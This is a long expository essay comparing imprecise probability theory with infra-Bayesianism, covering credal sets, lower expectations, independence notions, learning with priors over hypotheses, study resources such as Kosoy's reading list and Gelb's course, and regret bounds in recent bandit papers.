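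The last two functions can both come from one credal set. Suppose the set contains all mixtures of two distributions, one that gives an observation probability 1/2 and one that gives it probability 1. After the observation, an option is worth x under the first and y under the second. If the agent would have earned nothing without the observation, it values the option at min(0.5x, y), which becomes min(x, 2y) after normalization. If it would have earned the best possible reward of 1, it values the option at min(0.5x + 0.5, y).

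The function min(x, 2y) values a certain loss of 1 at −2, which a student of Walley would call incoherent. Appel and Kosoy would not have met this case in their first posts, because they allowed only payoffs between 0 and 1, and every infradistribution satisfies boundedness for those payoffs. They later allowed any bounded payoff because it made their theorems tidier, and the failure of boundedness then became visible.

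An infradistribution is crisp if every a-measure that can determine the minimum has a scale of 1 and a constant of 0. Nonzero constants break homogeneity, and unequal scales break the rule that adding a fixed amount to every payoff adds the same amount to the value. A newcomer who knows Walley's axioms can use them to quickly check which part of an a-measure causes an odd result.

### Prices, rewards and losses

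Imprecise probability, the older field, gets its numbers from betting prices. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* explains this for readers who know ordinary Bayesian theory. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of that theory, asked people for a single price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. C. A. B. Smith in 1961, and later Peter Williams, allowed the buying price to be lower than the selling price. Quaeghebeur teaches lower and upper expectations as these two prices, in a game between a gambler and a bookmaker.

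Wheeler also points out that the prices are relative to a status quo in which one receives nothing. An infra-Bayesian agent usually has no such status quo, because doing nothing is also a policy and leads to some history with some reward. It therefore uses the lower expectation to rank policies. To interpret the same number as a price the agent would pay, one must also specify what would happen without the trade.

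Infra-Bayesianism, like imprecise probability, treats bets as more basic than events. Wheeler notes that two lower previsions can give every event the same lower probability and still value a bet differently. In Walley's football example, the full set of judgements and the intervals alone differ in this way over the bet on a win against a draw. Infradistributions also assign values to payoffs, and probabilities of events are a special case.

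Signs cause more trouble. Gelb's course measures performance by loss, so smaller numbers are better and the worst case is a maximum. The earlier bet that wins 10 or loses 5 had a lower expectation of −0.5. Written as a loss, the same bet has a worst-case expectation of 0.5, which is an upper expectation in Walley's terms. The two are linked by a rule that Quaeghebeur calls conjugacy:

$$\overline{E}(f)=-\underline{E}(-f)$$

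The prefix "infra" suits a theory that minimizes reward over a set. Some writers change the prefix to "supra" when they use losses instead, because they then take the largest value over the set, but the agent is just as pessimistic. Appel and Kosoy's "ultradistributions" take the largest value over rewards, so they describe an optimistic agent. A supra-object and an ultradistribution can have the same formula, so readers have to check whether the values are losses or rewards to tell which is meant.

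A short dictionary covers most of the remaining vocabulary:

| Imprecise probability | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|
| Gamble | Reward or loss function |
| Coherent lower prevision | Crisp infradistribution, as a function of payoffs |
| Credal set (closed and convex) | Crisp infradistribution, as a set |
| Coherent upper prevision | Crisp ultradistribution |
| Vacuous model relative to an event | Sharp infradistribution |
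| Called-off gamble | Payoff of 0 on the branch that did not happen |

"Vacuous relative to an event" means that one knows only that the event happens, so the value of a payoff is its minimum over the event. The term "belief function" has different meanings in the two fields. In imprecise probability, it means a particular kind of lower probability from Dempster–Shafer theory, while the original infra-Bayesian posts used it for what is now called a "law".

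### Infinite histories

The two theories use the same probability distributions when there are finitely many outcomes, but often use different ones when there are infinitely many. *Finite additivity, complete additivity, and the comparative principle* describes the choice involved, which is between finite and countable additivity. Finite additivity requires the probability that at least one of finitely many mutually exclusive events occurs to equal the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity also requires this for an infinite sequence of such events. Most mathematicians assume countable additivity, although Andrey Kolmogorov, whose axioms made it standard, called it only an expedient for infinite cases.

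Lower previsions generalize de Finetti's theory, which does not assume countable additivity. A finitely additive distribution can give each whole number a probability of zero even though some whole number is certain to come up. If the number is the day on which a machine fails, the machine is certain to fail eventually, but the probability that it fails by any particular day is zero. Appel and Kosoy use countably additive measures, which rule this out. They considered finitely additive measures when they thought about allowing discontinuous payoffs, but expected such measures to cause trouble throughout their proofs.

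Walley's theory can represent complete ignorance about which whole number will come up. Under Appel and Kosoy's later definition, no infradistribution on the whole numbers can do so, because the definition requires some finite range of numbers to determine almost all of a payoff's value. One can get round this by adding an outcome for "never" and considering only payoffs that approach the payoff for "never" as the numbers grow.

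There is a similar difference in the meaning of "closed". A closed set contains the limits of its convergent sequences, so whether a set is closed depends on which sequences converge. Appel and Kosoy use the weak topology, in which distributions converge if the expected value of every continuous payoff converges. For example, the hypothesis that a 1 will appear at some point in an endless sequence of bits allows the first 1 to appear at any step, however late. In the weak topology, sequences whose first 1 appears later and later converge to the sequence of all 0s. The closed set therefore has to include that sequence too, and the hypothesis no longer guarantees anything.

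Under total variation, which compares the probabilities of all events, the sequences do not converge, and the original set is already closed. Gelb's course uses total variation to measure the distance between credal sets, so a reader can encounter both conventions within infra-Bayesianism. The choice between them matters less than this example suggests if the agent discounts future rewards. When two environments differ only after a million steps, the difference barely affects the agent's total discounted reward, and the weak topology also treats the environments as close.

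Quaeghebeur's day mostly covers finite sets of outcomes, so it would neither cause these misunderstandings nor prepare anyone for them. A reader who goes on to Walley's book, or to proofs about infinite histories, has to check which kind of additivity and which topology a theorem assumes before using it.

### Several kinds of independence

Lynch's two ways of combining credal sets, by assuming independence or by allowing any dependence, are not the only ones. Suppose each of two coins has a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and a ticket pays 1 if they land on the same side. What the ticket is worth depends on how the coins may be related:

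| What the hypothesis allows | Lower expectation |
|---|---|
| Each coin has its own fixed probability, and neither coin affects the other | 0.48 |
| The second coin's probability may depend on how the first landed, within 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Any dependence at all | 0 |

Quaeghebeur calls the first case complete independence. In the second case, the first coin is "epistemically irrelevant" to the second coin, because the set of probabilities for the second coin is the same whichever way the first landed. Appel and Kosoy's basic product of two infradistributions works this way. This suits their purpose because an environment may respond to what has already happened.

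The infra-Bayesian product depends on the order of its factors. Suppose a ticket pays 1 for two heads, nothing for heads and then tails, and 0.5 if the first coin lands tails. The ticket is worth 0.44 if the second coin's probabilities may depend on how the first lands, but 0.4 if the first coin's probabilities may depend on how the second lands. In imprecise probability, epistemic independence requires irrelevance in both directions, so a reader who takes the infra-Bayesian product to mean epistemic independence would expect the order not to matter.

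Complete independence also conflicts with the requirement that credal sets be convex. Quaeghebeur gives an example with two quantities that each have two possible values. The first is 0 with a probability between 2/5 and 3/5, and the second is negative with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. Averaging the independent joint distribution in which both probabilities are lowest with the one in which both are highest gives a probability of 0.2 that the first quantity is 0 and the second is negative. Independence would require 1/2 × 3/8, or 0.1875. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis must include such averages, so it cannot express complete independence exactly.

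If a coin has one unknown probability of heads, early tosses are evidence about later ones. But if the probability may change within its range from toss to toss, an agent with only this hypothesis can't learn from early tosses and should value the thousandth toss the same way it valued the first.

### One credal set or a prior over many

In imprecise probability, a single credal set usually represents everything an agent believes, whereas in infra-Bayesianism a credal set is only one hypothesis among many. This difference is probably the most likely to mislead, because both fields use the same name and formulas for the set, and because it changes what one should expect about learning.

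Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and someone who wants to assume nothing starts with the set of all priors over that bias. A ticket pays 1 if the next toss is heads, and its lower expectation is 0. The coin then lands heads ten times. In the robust Bayesian approach, which Quaeghebeur describes in the extra slides, one updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule. One of these priors puts all its weight on a 0.001 chance of heads. Ten heads are extremely unlikely under this prior but possible, and Bayes' rule cannot move weight to a bias that had none, so the probability of heads stays at 0.001. Other priors put all their weight on chances arbitrarily close to 0, so the ticket's lower expectation is still 0 and would remain 0 after any number of further heads.

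The usual remedy is a near-ignorance prior, a set that says nothing about the next toss but does say something about how tosses are related. The imprecise Dirichlet model is the best-known example. It adds s imaginary tosses with unknown results to the real ones. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads lies between

$$\frac{k}{n+s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{k+s}{n+s}$$

With s = 2, the interval runs from 0 to 1 before any tosses, and from 10/12 to 1 after ten heads. The model can learn because its set of priors is not completely uninformative. Before the first toss, every prior in the set already gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two tosses will match.

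But every prior in the imprecise Dirichlet model assumes a coin with a fixed bias. For the earlier coin, whose runs of heads and tails keep doubling in length, the model puts the probability of another head between 0.666 and 0.667 after the run of 1,024 heads, and the next 2,048 flips are tails. A set of priors protects an agent from picking the wrong prior, but not from an error that all the priors share. Someone who had learned to treat a narrow interval as knowledge would get no warning. For Kosoy's problem, the sets have to leave open how the world behaves, not only which prior is right.

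An infra-Bayesian could start with two equally weighted hypotheses. Under the first, the chance of heads is at most 0.5 on every toss, and under the second it is at least 0.8. The chance can vary from toss to toss under both. A ticket that pays 1 on heads has a lower expectation of 0 under the first and 0.8 under the second, so before any tosses it is worth 0.4.

Now suppose the agent can buy a ticket on the eleventh toss, for a price c, only if the first ten land heads. Under the "at most 0.5" hypothesis, ten heads have a probability of at most 1/1,024, and the worst case is that this happens and the next toss is tails. Under the other hypothesis, ten heads have a probability of at least 0.8^10, or about 0.107, and the ticket is then worth at least 0.8. If c is below 0.8, the plan to buy has a value of

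$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\tfrac{c}{1024}\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.107\,(0.8-c)$$

This is positive for any price below about 0.79. The agent has learned from the ten heads, since it would have paid only 0.4 without them. It could not learn to pay more than 0.8, however many heads it saw, unless it also had a hypothesis with a higher guarantee.

A specialist in imprecise probability could get the same 0.79 by merging the two hypotheses into one credal set and updating each member, because the two theories agree about a single bet with nothing at stake elsewhere. The merging is possible because a weighted average of two coherent lower expectations is coherent, a property Quaeghebeur lists. The older theory therefore allows a prior over credal sets, but it gives a student little reason to think of one, since the set already serves the purpose of a prior.

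The theories also differ when one of the hypotheses is complete ignorance, meaning that anything may happen on any toss. If this hypothesis replaces "at most 0.5" and the agent updates each member of the merged set, a ticket is worth 0.4 at the start but only 0.08 after ten heads.

| Starting belief | Value of a ticket at the start | Value after ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Every prior over a fixed bias | 0 | 0 |
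| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| "At most 0.5" and "at least 0.8" | 0.4 | 0.79 |
| "Anything" and "at least 0.8" | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The last row looks counterintuitive, because ten heads should support the hypothesis that favours heads. Quaeghebeur derives the explanation for a similar mixture that has a single distribution in place of "at least 0.8". The ignorant part of the mixture includes distributions that predicted the observation with certainty, so in the worst case that part gains weight from any observation that the other part did not predict with certainty.

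If the agent decided on each ticket separately in this way, it would never pay 0.6 for one, whatever it had seen. But suppose the agent is offered a ticket on each of 1,000 tosses, at 0.6 each, and compares complete plans. One plan is to keep buying until its total loss reaches 20 and then stop.

- Under the hypothesis that anything may happen, the plan loses at most 20.4.
- Under the hypothesis that the chance of heads is at least 0.8, each ticket has an expected profit of at least 0.2 and the agent will almost certainly never have to stop. The plan earns about 200.

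The average is about 90, compared with 0 for buying nothing. If the coin does favour heads, the agent collects its 200 without ever ruling out the other hypothesis. As far as its earnings are concerned, it learns by limiting how much money that hypothesis can cost it.

A reader who knows imprecise probability may see a vacuous set among the hypotheses and conclude that the agent can never learn anything. That conclusion is reasonable for a single credal set, as the example of the ten heads shows, but wrong for an agent that plans ahead, as the example of the 1,000 tickets shows. Kosoy's regret bounds concern agents that plan ahead, so a reader who makes this mistake could give up on the theory before reaching its main results.

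### An hour, a short course or Walley's book

Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to learn the useful parts of imprecise probability, so what follows are rough estimates.

An hour on credal sets would cover most of what the crisp theory needs. In that time, someone who knows ordinary probability could learn to draw a set of distributions over three outcomes, find lower expectations at its corners, and see why lower expectations aren't additive. A second hour of exercises would be useful, particularly if it included Walley's three axioms and the function min(x + 0.5, y), which breaks two of them. The student is unlikely to pick up a misleading habit, as long as they also hear that an infra-Bayesian agent has many such sets.

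A short course like the Munich day would probably take ten to twelve hours, including exercises and revision. Perhaps two hours of the teaching are directly relevant to infra-Bayesianism: the session on credal sets and most of the one on lower expectations. The rest introduces imprecise probability more broadly. It would help someone who wanted to read that field's papers, but it also covers prices, acceptable bets and the generalized Bayes rule, which the student would have to set aside or qualify when studying infra-Bayesianism.

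Walley's 1991 book has about 700 pages. At five to ten pages an hour, a fair speed for this kind of mathematics, it would take 70 to 140 hours, or two to four months at eight or nine hours a week. Like infra-Bayesianism, it considers only bounded payoffs, and Appel and Kosoy recommend it as the source for most results about crisp infradistributions. But it doesn't cover a-measures or the connection to reinforcement learning, and its theorems allow finitely additive probabilities. It makes more sense as a reference for someone already trying to prove something about credal sets, who could start with the chapters on coherent previsions and their representation by sets of distributions and skip most of the rest.

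## What the founders' reading list and Gelb's course teach first

Appel and Kosoy refer readers to Walley's book for results about credal sets, but Kosoy does not include it among the texts a newcomer should study. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, published in 2023, lists about thirty books, papers and talks, none of them about imprecise probability. One entry is simply "Robust/infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning", which presumably covers credal sets as part of infra-Bayesianism and not as a subject to learn beforehand.

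The founders seem to think a newcomer can do without imprecise probability. How far that inference holds depends on what they teach instead and who they expect their students to be.

### What is on the list

The mathematics on the list begins with the first four chapters of Kreyszig's functional analysis textbook, which include the Hahn–Banach theorem. It can be used to separate a convex set from a point outside it, and the duality between infradistributions and sets of a-measures depends on that separation. For probability, Kosoy picks chapters of Durrett's textbook that cover martingales and Markov chains. She also names texts on computational complexity, information theory, game theory and category theory.

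The largest part of the list is about learning. It includes books on Markov decision processes (models in which an agent's actions affect which state comes next), statistical learning and bandits, followed by six research papers from 2005 to 2023. Most of the papers are about how fast a reinforcement learner can reduce its regret.

Someone who worked through all this would still learn to reason about worst cases. *Bandit Algorithms*, for example, has a part on adversarial bandits, where an opponent may set the payoffs in any way and the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best single option in hindsight. Credal sets also appear, under the name "incomplete models", in Kosoy's 2017 forecasting paper, which she lists as bonus material.

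Kosoy called the list flawed when she published it. She said that many entries might not be the best sources for their topics and that she had not read all of them cover to cover. She invited readers to suggest better ones. She has since said that she still uses the list with her trainees at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and keeps it more or less up to date.

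### Reinforcement learning before credal sets

According to Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, the 2020 posts were not written for teaching, although they contain some results that appear nowhere else. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is a better starting point for beginners. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned the course, and Gelb continued it at CORAL, a research group consisting of Kosoy and Appel. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first of the course's five parts, Gelb thanks Kosoy for suggestions, including the mathematical examples. Kosoy therefore probably approves of the order of topics.

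Part one is about non-realizability. Besides the size of the world, Gelb gives the example of an AI that can modify itself, which requires a model of itself that cannot be perfect. Credal sets appear only at the end, when Ingrid needs one to turn down Omega's bets, and Gelb leaves the definition for later.

Part two covers only ordinary reinforcement learning. Gelb introduces it with a bird that can step on any of three levers, which deliver seeds with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. A bird that knows these probabilities always steps on the first lever and gets no seed a tenth of the time. One that always steps on the third gets no seed seven tenths of the time, so its regret is the difference, 0.6. Gelb then explains when an agent can learn. Suppose that in one environment a first step to the left leads to heaven forever and a first step to the right leads to hell, while in another the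 outcomes are reversed. No agent can have low regret in both, however patient it is, so the pair is not learnable.

Gelb has good reason to teach this before credal sets, because a specialist in imprecise probability might know none of it, and without it they could not say what the main theorems of infra-Bayesianism are about.

### How much imprecise probability the course contains

Gelb defines credal sets at the start of part three and describes them as classical objects of imprecise probability theory. The explanation takes roughly a quarter of that part. Gelb identifies the distributions over two outcomes with the points between 0 and 1, and uses intervals to illustrate the requirement that a credal set be closed and convex.

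The example used to explain these sets is an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. At first, the probability of drawing red may be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who learns that at most 25 balls are red can narrow the range to between 0 and 1/4, but has no grounds for preferring one value in it to another.

Gelb's next example has a different credal set for each person. William has two cats, Carl has fewer than two, and Amalie may have any number up to two. If each cat counts as a loss of 1, the worst-case expected losses are 2 for William, 1 for Carl and 2 for Amalie. In an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, the credal set depends instead on the agent's policy. Gelb calls such a hypothesis a crisp causal law. In one example, an observation follows the agent's first action with probability 1/12 in one environment and 1 in another. If a law allows both environments, the observation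 can have any probability from 1/12 to 1 under a policy that starts with that action.

This is most of the imprecise probability in the course. Its outline does not include buying and selling prices, Walley's axioms, lists of acceptable bets or the generalized Bayes rule. A reader gets the set, the worst-case expectation and a short argument for convexity, then returns to learning theory.

The next step is to define regret for hypotheses of this kind. Suppose there are two hypotheses about the bird's first lever, each with a weight of one half. Under one, the lever's chance of giving seeds is between 0.6 and 0.9, and under the other it is between 0.1 and 0.4. The second lever gives seeds half the time under both hypotheses, and going without seeds is a loss of 1.

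| Policy | Worst-case loss, 0.6 to 0.9 | Worst-case loss, 0.1 to 0.4 | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first lever | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Always the second lever | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Best for that hypothesis | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |

The regret under each hypothesis is the difference from the last row, and Gelb calls the average of the two regrets infra-regret. A patient bird can bring infra-regret close to zero by trying the first lever often enough to tell which hypothesis holds.

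One reader of part three asked about this average. They understood why a hypothesis should be a set, but found it strange to assign probabilities to hypotheses and then reason from the worst case within each. Someone answered under the post that one can start with a prior that favours simple descriptions of the world, and replace each description with a coarser law that the agent can handle. Because regret is never negative, the average also limits the regret under each hypothesis. If the average is 0.01 and a hypothesis has a weight of 0.05, the regret under that hypothesis is at most 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

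So this reader had no trouble with the credal set but got stuck on the prior over credal sets, where a background in imprecise probability is least likely to help. Part three also has harder mathematics. Gelb puts the longer arguments in the *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability*, which uses the weak topology on distributions over infinite histories.

### Tigers and games

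Part four, *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, uses credal sets to describe how the world changes from one step to the next. In its main example, a conservation group decides each year whether to protect a population of Sumatran tigers from poachers. With protection, the population has a 0.06 chance of dying out that year. Without it, the chance is between 0.08 and 0.2, depending on how well the tigers' habitats connect, which is hard to measure.

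To see how an agent plans with such a model, suppose that protection carries a loss of 0.1 a year and that each year without tigers carries a loss of 1. In the last year, protection comes too late to make a difference, so the group does nothing. In the year before, protection has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.06, or 0.16, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.2 in the worst case, so the group protects the tigers. If it had used the middle of the interval, 0.14, it would have done nothing.

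One then works backwards. With two years still to follow, extinction would cost 2, and a surviving population has a worst-case cost of 0.16 from then on. Protection costs

$$0.1+0.06\times 2+0.94\times 0.16\approx 0.37$$

and doing nothing costs 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.16, or about 0.53, in the worst case. The method is fast whenever it is easy to find the worst distribution in each credal set. If the set has finitely many corners, one only needs to check those, which is a skill that an hour on credal sets would teach.

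Part four also shows where a credal set can come from. Suppose a detailed model has two states for a living population. One has poorly connected habitats and a 0.2 chance of extinction, and the other has better connected habitats and a 0.08 chance. An agent that cannot track the difference can merge them into one state, with an extinction chance anywhere from 0.08 to 0.2. Any worst-case guarantee a policy has in the simpler model also holds in the detailed one. The agent uses a set here because its own model is coarse. The SIPTA day in Munich leaves out this reason for using credal sets.

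The choice of a worst distribution at each step can also be treated as the move of a second player in a game. That lets Gelb take over a result from Tian and colleagues, who studied learning in games with an unobserved opponent. If there are |S| states, |A| actions and E episodes of H steps each, their algorithm has a total regret of order

$$H^2\sqrt[3]{|S|\,|A|\,E^2}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Appel and Kosoy later obtained

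$$H\sqrt{|S|^3\,|A|\,E}$$

Making the average regret per episode ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many episodes under the first bound and only 100 times as many under the second. But an efficient algorithm achieves the first bound, and Gelb lists as an open problem whether any efficient algorithm can match the second bound's dependence on E. A student who knew the literature on learning in games could have found the first result without having heard of Walley.

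### Beyond credal sets

Gelb leaves the more general objects for part five, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*. The basic object there is a contribution, a measure whose total may be less than one. The course uses contributions mainly for problems with a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, an open box holds 1,000 and a closed box holds either 1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one, and the predictor has filled the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the open one.

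The original posts handled this with what Appel and Kosoy called the Nirvana trick. Each hypothesis includes a fixed prediction, and an agent that acts against that prediction receives an enormous reward, so in the worst case the prediction is always right. A contribution achieves the same result more simply, because the probability of a wrong prediction can vanish and so add nothing to the loss.

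The loss is the share of the largest possible prize, 1,001,000, that the agent misses. If the agent takes only the closed box, the loss is 0.001 when the predictor expected this and 0 when it did not, because that case vanishes. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.001, compared with 0.999 if the agent takes both boxes, so the agent takes only the closed box.

Contributions can express more than credal sets, but not everything in the 2020 posts. For rewards between 0 and 1, a contribution with a total of 0.7 corresponds to an a-measure with a scale of 0.7 and a constant of 0.3, so the scale and constant always sum to 1. The agent in the COPY and REVERSE HEADS example valued its options at min(x + 0.5, y) after seeing heads. The first term has a scale of 1 and a constant of 0.5, which sum to more than 1, and no set of contributions gives this function.

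The course's outline doesn't include updating on evidence, and its agents choose complete policies in advance. A reader used to conditioning each distribution separately may therefore finish the course without seeing the example that shows what is wrong with doing so. Readers who want to understand the update rule still need the older posts or some exercises.

### Learning the mathematics from exercises

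Before Gelb's course existed, Appel commented under the first post to recommend learning the theory through a set of exercises instead of reading the posts. He thought people get better feedback and remember more when they prove things themselves than when they slog through old posts. He admitted that the exercises barely explained why anyone would want the theory, and that he had not calibrated their difficulty.

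Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022), in *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, published the first sheet for people who want to write their own proofs. It guides them towards the theorem that every infradistribution is the minimum over a set of a-measures. They start with functions of one variable and show that a concave function is the lowest point, at each x, of all the straight lines that lie above it. Take the function x − x²/2 for x between 0 and 1. The line that touches it at t is

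$$(1-t)\,x+\tfrac{t^2}{2}$$

At x = 0.4, the lowest of these lines is the one with t = 0.4. Its value there is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.32, which is also the value of the function. The slope of 0.6 is the scale of an a-measure, and 0.08 is its constant. Later problems replace the single number x with a list of payoffs, and the slope with a measure.

One reader posted solutions to most of the sheet and recognized the result only at the end: "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat." This suggests that one can reach this result through analysis alone, without thinking about bets or unknown probabilities, although the reader did not mention what else they had studied. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* defines even basic terms such as "vector space", but another reader warned that people without a mathematical background might get stuck, or think they had proved something when they had not, and suggested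 adding a guide to writing proofs.

### What trainees and hires need to know

The calls for researchers and trainees, like Abram Demski's advertisement for someone to explain the theory, show a preference for general mathematics and learning theory. In April 2022, *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* advertised a research job with Kosoy at ALTER, an Israeli charity. In 2025, Kosoy sought two to four trainees through *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* and planned to select them partly with a test of mathematical problems. That programme fell through for lack of money, and in January 2026 she invited applications to work with her through the PIBBSS summer fellowship.

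| Call | Main requirement | An advantage |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022, research job | Original theorems | Learning theory, algorithmic information theory, complexity theory, functional analysis |
| February 2025, mentorship | Strong mathematics, original theorems | Fields on the reading list |
| January 2026, fellowship | Strong mathematics, original theorems | Fields on the reading list |

None of the three mentions imprecise probability, even though two of the example projects for 2025 were about credal sets, one on the learnability of decision rules for them and the other on drawing them as diagrams. When someone asked who would be ideal for the 2022 job, the answer was "maybe Maria-Florina Balcan or Constantinos Daskalakis", both theoretical computer scientists known for work on learning and games. ALTER also offered a $50,000 prize for the best contribution to the agenda by October 2023,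 so people without the usual credentials had a way to get involved.

Kosoy's side has also produced teaching material for people who lack the background. She recorded lectures on the agenda for her MATS trainees in the winter of 2024, to go with the reading list. A second set of recordings teaches statistical learning theory to people who want to do research on the agenda but need to catch up first. These appear to come from a course that Gergely and Kōshin announced in *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course* and offered in the spring of 2025. It took four hours a week for six weeks, with half the time spent on problem sets. Applicants needed the mathematical skill of a university mathematics student but no knowledge of the field. The topics included bandits, Markov decision processes and how much data a learner needs. The organizers described infra-Bayesianism as a topic for later courses.

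The founders and their colleagues thus expect a lot of preparation. Gergely and Kōshin regarded twenty-four hours, about twice what a short course in imprecise probability would take, as only the first part of the preparation for infra-Bayesianism.

### What the omission is evidence of

Kosoy may have left out imprecise probability because she recommends the kind of thing she learned herself, and she knew little of the subject when she began. She had learned of it well before she made the list, since the 2020 posts already described infra-Bayesianism as building on imprecise probability, and in 2022 she could name the economics paper with the right update rule. She also didn't restrict the list to books she knew well. But people may still underrate a subject they managed without, and her comments on the list don't rule this out.

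A lack of space is a less convincing explanation, because the list has room for tree automata and the lambda calculus and could have fitted a chapter of Walley. The list does serve the whole learning-theoretic agenda, and infra-Bayesianism is only part of that. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, in which Kosoy sought funding for a third researcher at CORAL, describes three areas of work and mentions infra-Bayesianism only under interactions between several agents.

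The agreement between the sources is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they mostly repeat one person's judgement. The 2025 and 2026 calls refer applicants to the reading list, and Gelb wrote the course with Kosoy's help.

The most direct advice on the order of study came in 2022, when somebody asked under the job advertisement how to prepare for this kind of work. The reply was to start with the second of the original posts, "Basic Inframeasure Theory", and continue through the sequence. It linked to a discussion of how to learn mathematics for anyone who found the posts too hard, but did not mention imprecise probability. The founders have since stopped recommending those posts to beginners, but the replacement also starts directly with infra-Bayesianism.

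The founders therefore seem to think that the people they want to train don't need a separate course in imprecise probability. Those people typically have a doctorate in mathematics or computer science, or are working on one, and can learn what a credal set is from a few paragraphs by Gelb. The founders' view is much weaker evidence about what a reader who has never written a proof needs. Such a reader might get useful practice from a slow introduction to credal sets with finitely many outcomes, but would still have to learn about policies and regret before most of part three made sense.

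## What recent infra-Bayesian papers take from imprecise probability

Finished research is a useful check on the founders' advice because readers can see which concepts its proofs use. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's master's thesis (2024), brought credal sets into the theory of bandits, which studies repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended this to agents that make several moves in a row. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak then asked which of these problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. Meanwhile, Aryal and colleagues, a team from the mentoring programme SPAR, built an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on small problems.

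All four papers take credal sets, lower expectations and maximin from imprecise probability, and very little else. The three theory papers are mostly about regret, and readers need to know its definition to understand the results.

### Regret against a guaranteed reward

In a bandit problem, an agent picks one of several "arms" in each round and receives a reward. In the simplest version, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. Kosoy's version replaces each distribution with a credal set, which is also fixed but unknown. Whenever the agent picks an arm, the environment may use any distribution in that arm's set, and which one it uses may depend on everything that has happened so far. A hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. The agent knows which hypotheses are possible but not which one is true.

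The benchmark is what the agent could guarantee itself if it knew the true hypothesis, which is the lower expectation of the best arm. Over N rounds, the regret is

$$R_N=N\max_x \underline{E}[r\mid x]\;-\;E\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\Big]$$

where x is an arm and r the reward.

Suppose the mean reward of the first arm lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and that of the second lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The lower expectations are 0.4 and 0.3, so the benchmark is 0.4. An agent that averages 0.45 over 1,000 rounds has a regret of 400 − 450, or −50. The regret is negative because the environment was better than the worst case.

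Kosoy, and later Appel and Kosoy, use worst-case regret, which is the largest regret over all the environments that fit the hypothesis. It can't be negative, because in one of these environments every arm's expected reward is always its lower expectation, and no arm's lower expectation exceeds the benchmark. For example, an agent that always picks the second arm has a worst-case regret of 100 over 1,000 rounds.

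The usual benchmark for bandits with a hostile environment is the best single arm in hindsight. If the second arm would have averaged 0.8 over the same 1,000 rounds, the agent that averaged 0.45 has a regret of 350 in hindsight, although it did better than the guarantee. Low regret in hindsight implies low regret against the guarantee, because the arm with the best guarantee would have earned at least 400. The reverse isn't true, so Kosoy describes her notion of regret as the weaker one.

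There is little reason to settle for the weaker notion when there are only a few arms. Kosoy and Pathak point out that with finitely many arms, Exp3, a standard algorithm for hostile environments, already has low regret without using credal sets. The case for the weaker notion is stronger when there are too many arms to try or when an episode contains many moves.

Suppose that an episode consists of 20 yes-or-no moves, and the environment gives a reward of 1 only if the agent enters one secret sequence out of about a million. The best plan in hindsight gets 1 in every episode, so an agent needs to find the sequence to have low regret in hindsight. But if the true hypothesis allows the environment to give no reward whatever the agent does, the infra-Bayesian benchmark is 0, and the agent has no regret against it even if it never finds the sequence. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem by Tian and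 colleagues that gives a family of problems in which regret in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

### What the theory papers prove, and what they borrow

The thesis gives a simplified example of setting a city's traffic lights. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. A hypothesis fixes the expected number of leisure trips but leaves the split between beach and cinema open, because it depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. There are infinitely many ways to set the lights, and drivers may switch abruptly when a setting passes some threshold. Standard bandit theories therefore don't apply.

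Kosoy proved that her algorithm's regret in such problems grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on the average regret per round is about ten times smaller. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the main term of the general bound is

$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{N}$$

The number of arms does not appear. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent equations that a hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome. R measures the size of the hypotheses. S describes how squarely the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. If they only graze its edge, S is small, and a small error in the equations can change the credal set greatly.

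Appel and Kosoy reduced the factor D_Z² to D_Z. They also gave a general test of whether the regret in a problem can grow no faster than the number of rounds raised to some fixed power below one. Gelb's course compares their bound for tasks with several moves to the result of Tian and colleagues.

Neither of those papers covers computation time. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm that still has regret of order √N, provided that the arms form a ball, the possible outcomes form another ball, and the equations and rewards are linear. They also proved that several small changes to this setting make the problem NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm for all cases.

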